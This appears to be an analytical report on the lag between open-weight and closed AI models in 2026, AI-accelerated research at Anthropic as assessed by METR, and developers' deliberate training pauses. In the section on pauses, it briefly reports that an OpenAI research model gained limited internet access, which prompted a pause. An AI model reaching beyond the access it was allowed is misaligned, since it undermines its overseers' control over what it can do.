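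Lags in cybersecurity have been longer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months for two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

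The two cybersecurity estimates overlap, so they may not disagree. Counting back by Epoch AI's lag gives March or April 2026, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which had unusually strong hacking abilities. A jump like that can temporarily lengthen the lag, because trailing models that improve steadily but haven't reached the new level are still matched with models from before the jump.

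A developer can also limit its own model's abilities on purpose. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum. The model's score on Moonshot's attack-writing test dropped from 90.5% to 81.0%. Once the parameters are public, the developer can't block misuse or withdraw the model, so it has more reason to leave such abilities out than a company that keeps its parameters private.

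### Tests that no longer separate models

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark is suited to the models of a particular period. Once nearly all models score well on a test, it can no longer show a gap between them, so a follower appears to have caught up.

Cloutier and colleagues therefore divide the history of language models into three eras, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic, and use different tests for each. In every era a leading company jumped ahead with a new approach and the others worked out how to copy it. Open-weight developers matched the closed model that began each new era in half the time they had taken in the previous one. This doesn't conflict with Raschka's irregular lags, because he compares followers with a leader that keeps improving, while Cloutier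 and colleagues compare them with a fixed model.

Amazon's results for its open-weight model, Ergo, illustrate the problem with old tests. Amazon (2026) tested several models on DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, and on private software tasks from its businesses, which it kept out of Ergo's training.

| Model | Open or closed | DeepSWE (public) | Amazon's private software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
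| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 69.2 | 55.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 69.5 | 44.3 |

The public test, DeepSWE, barely separates models of different generations, whoever made them. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 by almost 7 points on DeepSWE but lost to it by 27 on the private test. GPT-5.5, an older closed model, was within about two points of Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but 30 points behind it on the private test. Kimi's results therefore aren't enough to conclude that Moonshot tuned its model to the public test.

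There is also some sign of tuning to public benchmarks. GLM-5.3 scored nearly the same as GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE, which is public, but 11 points lower on the private tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-5.5 shrank from 9 points on DeepSWE to 3 on the private tasks. If the private tasks are a fair test, public benchmarks overstate these two open models' ability somewhat, though by much less than 27 points. Amazon chose the private tasks and built Ergo for this kind of work, so results on them are less reliable evidence about Ergo.

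A large gap in points can also correspond to a short lag. Closed models' scores on Amazon's tasks rose from 55 (GPT-5.5, April) to 81 (GPT-6 Astra, September) in a little over four months. K3.1 Pro scored 58.6, so it was between 2 and 6.5 months behind on this test when Moonshot published its parameters, in line with the other estimates. On FrontierSWE v2, another programming test in Amazon's comparison, it was more than five months behind, since it scored slightly below Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released in May.

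The longest lag comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), which had models play the board game Risk against one another with a time limit. Kimi K2.6 played about as well as GPT-4.1 and slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out 10 to 13 months before it, depending on which of Gemini's release dates one uses. Few developers would train a model for timed games of Risk, so tuning is unlikely to have helped any of them. But the time limit favors fast models, and GPT-5.1 beat newer OpenAI models in the study, so the age of the rivals a model matches at Risk is a poor measure of its general ability.

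### A forecast that the gap would close

In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, checked how far open-weight models were behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) reported that a straight line through the data would reach zero on 3 December 2026.

Dborin had some doubts about this forecast. When he repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement came from programming, where the lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two. On most other tests, it had grown moderately. A headline index weighted heavily toward programming could therefore show the gap closing while open models fell further behind in other areas.

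On 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure. The forecast of zero days was wrong, though it had looked more plausible a few weeks earlier. In October K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, two points more than Fable 5.1 and three fewer than Opus 5.5, which was then about a month old. Anthropic and OpenAI released better models in November, and the gap widened again.

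A straight line was a poor choice for such a forecast. Followers can cut a lag from fifteen months to five by learning known methods, but to cut it to zero they have to invent new ones as quickly as the leader does. Extending the trends in Mozilla's data would give a similar forecast. In that data, time horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months and then take the lead, but nothing in the record so far suggests that this is about to happen.

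### What Moonshot credits for Kimi K3

Moonshot has published more about its methods than the closed companies have. *Kimi K3* (2026), the model's technical report, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. According to the report, better designs and data made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2, released a year earlier. The report also describes reinforcement learning (RL) on general, agentic and programming tasks.

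According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, which summarises the report, developers of open models had kept improving their RL while model size stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot expected this approach to hit a ceiling, so it made K3 larger. The largest Chinese models before K3 had 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

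Several changes contributed to the efficiency gain. Kimi Delta Attention reduces the computation and memory that long texts need. Attention Residuals let each layer draw selectively on earlier layers, whereas older designs add them all up. K3 also divides its network into 896 experts and uses only 16 of them for each token.

We can make a rough comparison of size and efficiency. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives that model 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, so its pretraining took about

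6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) = 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

If Moonshot trained K3 on the same amount of text as K2, it needed 3.25 times as much compute, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Multiplying this increase by the 2.5-fold efficiency gain gives an eightfold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, the larger model accounts for 56% of the increase and better methods for 44%. If Moonshot trained K3 on more text than K2, the share due to compute would be higher. The yearly efficiency gain of 2.5 is close to the estimates of about 3 from statistical studies, although Moonshot measured the gain itself.

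Moonshot AI concedes in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3, the larger model, trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and is noticeably less pleasant to use. In Moonshot's comparison, K3 scored 88.3 on command-line work, about level with Sol's 88.8. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, it scored 43.5, close to Sol's 44.5 but ten points below Fable 5.

### More RL on the same base

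K3.1 Pro is a better test of RL because Moonshot did not pretrain a new model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more post-training compute, most notably for RL in hundreds of subjects at once. The table shows independent results for both models, taken from Franzen (2026), *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

| Test | What it measures | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
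|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench | Tasks in business software | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 23% | 25% |
| Intelligence Index | Combination of tests | 44 | 55 |

The extra training helped most with tasks in which the model uses tools, checks the result and tries again. A computer can often grade such tasks. Gains in physics and expert knowledge were small. Moonshot reports a rise from 56.0% to 61.2% on its own test of long programming jobs, so the improvement varied greatly even within programming.

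This agrees with the results of DeepSeek and Cursor, whose models also gained a lot from RL on a fixed base. Within about three months, Moonshot cut its lag from 95 days to 64 and its price by a third, without a new pretraining run. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of RL, because Moonshot removed the cybersecurity material from an intermediate stage of training before RL, so it must have redone some of that stage. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the gain came from the distillation that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse the company of.

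K3.1 Pro remained far behind in some areas. In Moonshot's own comparison, it scored 38.1 on a test of scientific computing, compared with 63.3 for Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a much smaller open model (375 billion total parameters, 23 billion active). That model comes close to closed models on agentic tasks, but expert-level science remains its main weakness.

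### Amazon Ergo and the shortage of chips

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion total parameters and 55 billion active ones, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*. Its active parameter count is a little over half that of Kimi K3. Ergo scores 323 on Raschka's index, 14 points below K3.1 Pro. This ranking is consistent with larger models being more capable, but a comparison of two models from different companies is weak evidence, and Ergo did better than K3.1 Pro on Amazon's private tasks.

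Inexperience may explain Ergo's lag better than a lack of hardware does. Amazon designs its own AI chips and runs one of the largest cloud businesses, yet its model was 175 days behind, compared with 64 for Moonshot's. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon had assembled the team only 11 months earlier. Amazon also wanted a fast, cheap model, which is a reason to keep it small.

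Chinese developers have far less hardware than American ones. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

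If followers had 7% of the leader's compute for each model, their lags should be much longer than they are. Suppose both sides' compute grows fourfold a year and catch-up progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year. The lag would then be log(1/0.07) / log(4 × 3) years, or about 13 months. If catch-up progress cut the compute needed thirtyfold a year, the lag would still be almost 7 months. A three-month lag would require a cut of about 10,000-fold a year, which is implausible.

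More likely, the two sides' training runs differ much less in size than their largest data centres do. A run of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP would occupy about 5,400 chips for two months if they were used as efficiently as in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Even with three times as much text, K3 would have needed only about 16,000 chips for the same two months. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so a leading model doesn't necessarily require a run that fills the largest data centre.

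A shortage of chips probably does more harm outside the final training run, because a company also needs chips to try out new methods, run RL on long tasks and serve customers. Followers can skip some of the experiments by using published methods and distillation, but a company that wants to lead can't. The short lags are therefore compatible with a large American hardware advantage, though they count against the idea that this advantage alone keeps followers a year or more behind.

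### Prices and profit margins

Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. That is half the price of Opus 5.5 and a fifth of the price of Fable 5.1, the model it matched. Ergo costs $1 and $3 on Amazon's cloud service.

The models again differ less in cost per task than in price per token. On Amazon's software tasks, Ergo cost $1.41 per task and K3.1 Pro $1.58, a difference of about 10%. If Amazon paid the list prices, Ergo must have used at least 1.8 times as many tokens as K3.1 Pro.

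Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that open models will destroy the leading companies' margins, though they consider the outlook less bleak than that. In their view, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and agentic tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, were open-weight in August 2026. (Customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in those figures.)

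Closed models also provide cheap competition. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same per token as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and came out five weeks before Moonshot published that model's parameters.

Open models are also less of a threat than you might expect from their prices. Mozilla's survey of developers found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to a lack of good tools. Large open models are also difficult to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 connected AI chips for K3, so most customers have to rent it from a hosting company.

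Hosting companies and open-weight developers also have to cover their costs. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its prices for written tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first list-price increase Mozilla recorded for an open model.

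## AI-assisted research at Anthropic and the length of its lead

Rivals have stayed close behind the leader partly by learning methods that someone else had already found. A leader could extend its lead if its own models helped it find new methods faster than rivals could learn the old ones. In November 2026, the evaluator METR published an assessment of Anthropic that gave the most detailed evidence so far that this may have begun.

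A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens for the work. Lorica notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capability and safety work.

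### The estimate of a doubled pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks with clear answers. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

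Including unreleased models changes the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7 and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) With only the released models, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single step up with Mythos Preview and then continued at its old pace.

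The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration isn't real, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current increase in the pace of progress, rather than 80% of the progress itself. If the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, or about 38% of the present pace. Without AI, Anthropic would be improving 1.18 times as fast as before.

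METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, which is compatible with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic began using large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) a year after OpenAI did. A single slope fitted to the whole year can't show whether the main cause changed partway through. METR had information besides the slope, but its reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI are not public.

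AI helps researchers find better data and better RL tasks sooner, so AI-assisted research is not an alternative to size, RL and algorithmic progress as an explanation for jumps. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

Even a doubled pace would imply a great deal of help from AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers what that pace would require of researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

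Effective compute grows through both efficiency gains and training compute. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of growth. Doubling the total would raise it from two units to four. If training compute still contributes one, efficiency gains must contribute three, so researchers have to find them three times as fast. If efficiency gains normally contribute two thirds of the growth, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

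Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments stays the same, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times as much because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

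The agreement is limited evidence, because the square root is an assumption. Tripling the rate of discovery would take 4.8 times as much labour if labour had an exponent of 0.7 and experiments 0.3, but 39 times as much if the exponents were swapped. The staff's figures are also impressions rather than measurements.

Cotra warns in the subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A lead of a few months could then matter enormously. But the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the scarcity of chips for experiments would both work against compounding, and the estimate of a doubling is uncertain.

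### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check its analysis.

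As with Mythos Preview, the stated reason for the secrecy suggests better methods rather than more chips, though companies keep most of their research secret anyway.

Anthropic left important details out of an earlier public disclosure. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

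The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2, and almost the same evidence can place a company on either side of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

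### Google's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI was not significantly speeding up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

In an interview published on 29 November, by contrast, Google's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI systems that help Google's researchers design models, generate training data and find faults. AI agents also control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini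 models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. If ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research labour to keep the same pace, and AI could supply that labour without visibly speeding up progress. Kavukcuoglu also spoke more than a month after the October report, and Google's use of AI may have changed in between.

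However, the interview contains no measurement to compare with the steady index. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the 36 days from 13 October to 18 November, but they offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, and four such releases can involve much less progress than four successive generations. Google's experience is therefore a reason not to assume that every company that uses AI heavily in research doubles its pace as Anthropic did.

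### The models Anthropic has not released

Outsiders usually measure a company's lead by comparing its products with those of its rivals. If the company uses its best model internally before selling it, that model is further ahead of rivals' products than anything the company sells. The loss and capability records that Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, and 机器之心 gives their scores.

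| Internal model | Pretraining loss | AECI | First released Claude with at least that AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 | Opus 5.5, in September |
| September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 | None by 4 December |
| November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 | None by 4 December |

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November with a pretraining loss of 0.237, matched the August model's loss about three months later. The August model may have been an early version of Fable 5.2, though Anthropic has not said so. Opus 5.5 matched the August model on AECI after only about a month, because it got more capability out of a weaker base model. But more than nine weeks after the end of September, no released Claude had matched the September model.

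Two to three months is therefore a fair estimate of Anthropic's recent release delay. Mythos Preview roughly fits this estimate. Anthropic's staff had an early version six weeks before the announcement, and the public waited fifteen weeks for a model of that class.

To estimate how far a follower's product is behind Anthropic's internal models, we can add this delay to the product's public lag. The best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed products in early December, so it was probably five to six months behind Anthropic's internal models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes American companies as up to 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That is a longer lead than most public comparisons show, which may be partly because he sees models that outsiders can't test.

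But followers have unreleased models as well. The full sum is

lag between internal models = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

If Anthropic and OpenAI wait equally long before releasing their models, the lag between their public models is the same as the lag between their internal ones. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is about two months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate of improvement. Anthropic's best internal model has a loss 0.012 below Fable 5.2's, or about three months of progress at Anthropic's rate. By this rough measure, unreleased models add only about a month to Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

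The sum could change after post-training. Anthropic's internal model is 6.9 AECI points ahead of Fable 5.2, but nobody has published a score for OpenAI's internal model.

An unreleased model earns no money from customers. Its value to Anthropic lies mainly in the research it speeds up.

### How a constant lag becomes a wider gap

A follower can stay the same number of months behind a leader and still fall further behind in ability. Suppose a leader has a score of 150 and has been gaining 15 points a year, so a follower three months behind has 146.25. If the leader then doubles its pace to 30 points a year, three months later a follower that is still three months behind will trail by 7.5 points, up from 3.75.

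The table compares two possible followers. One doubles its pace three months after the leader does, and the other never speeds up.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader | Follower that speeds up three months later | Follower that keeps the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 146.25 | 146.25 |
| 3 | 157.5 | 150 | 150 |
| 6 | 165 | 157.5 | 153.75 |
| 12 | 180 | 172.5 | 161.25 |

The follower that speeds up stays three months behind, but its gap in points doubles from 3.75 to 7.5. Customers would notice the wider gap, although a chart of lags in months would not show it. The follower that keeps its old pace is 18.75 points behind after a year. Its score is then 161.25, which the leader passed after four and a half months, so its lag has grown to seven and a half months.

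The two followers have identical scores for the first three months, so a lag measured soon after the leader accelerates doesn't show whether rivals are keeping up. Anthropic's acceleration began about a year before November 2026, which is long enough for a difference to appear.

### OpenAI and Google in November 2026

On public tests, Anthropic's lead was short. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record ECI score of 174 two days after the model's release on 9 November. Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it by 17 November. OpenAI can't have copied Fable 5.2 in eight days, so it must have been developing a model of similar ability at the same time.

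How the models rank depends on the test. Artificial Analysis placed GPT-6.2 Astra second on its Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5.2 and two points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but found it poor at software engineering. That weakness could matter for a company that wants AI to speed up its own research, much of which is programming.

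The leader charged no premium either. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, the same prices Anthropic charged for Fable 5.2.

Anthropic's lead is slightly longer on its own index, the AECI. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, three points below Fable 5.2 and about a point below Opus 5.5, which came out in September. That puts OpenAI's public models about two months behind. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so the comparison probably favours Claude.

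The trend is more informative than the current gap. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 was 8.5 AECI points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By November 2026, Anthropic was three points ahead. Over that period, Anthropic's released models gained about 23 points a year and OpenAI's gained about 17. OpenAI also lost ground on the ECI, going from about five points ahead to a tie.

Anthropic has been improving faster than its closest rival, but it used most of that advantage to catch up. If both companies kept improving at these rates for another year, Anthropic's lead would grow from three points to between eight and nine, or from under two months to more than four. This difference in rates is the best public evidence that its lead could get longer.

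There are good reasons to doubt that the difference will last. OpenAI's pretraining has improved much faster since February 2026, and the benefit may take time to appear in finished models. OpenAI's researchers also have AI tools about as good as the ones Anthropic sells. If research speeds up because of better tools, a company two months behind should get each increase in speed about two months later, like the follower in the example that keeps a constant lag. A leader would pull away only if rivals made less progress with similar tools, perhaps because they lacked chips for experiments or used AI less well.

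### Pauses and delays

A leader can also give up part of its lead on purpose. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to an essay by Amodei quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment (making it behave as intended). No incident prompted the decision.

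Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At 23 AECI points a year, six weeks of progress is 2.6 points, almost all of Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra. A company also loses more progress for each week it waits when it is improving faster. At its old pace of 15.5 points a year, Anthropic would have lost only 1.8 points by waiting six weeks.

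The actual setback may be smaller, because delaying pretraining does not stop other work. Anthropic can keep post-training its existing base models, as it probably did for Fable 5.1. It also has two internal models better than anything it sells. Customers might not notice the delay until well into 2027, when they would otherwise have received the postponed model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's page points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety work, which could slow it down for longer than six weeks.

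OpenAI's pause was shorter but covered more. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than seven weeks after the pause ended and tied for first place on the ECI. The pause evidently didn't keep OpenAI from matching its rivals, although the model might have come out a week or two earlier without it.

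Another of Anthropic's measures directly limits the use of AI to speed up AI research. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later models. Researchers can use the previous model in the meantime, so they go without only the new model's improvements. If each internal model is a modest improvement, the wait slows research very little. It would slow research much more if a single new model could greatly speed it up, which is also when evaluators would most need the two weeks.

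A company that delays alone loses some of its lead or falls further behind. If all the leading companies stopped for the same six weeks, their order and the gaps between them would stay roughly the same. Amodei wants legislation to pace frontier AI development. He also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic can influence other companies more when it is ahead. That gives Anthropic a reason to limit how much of its lead it gives up by itself.
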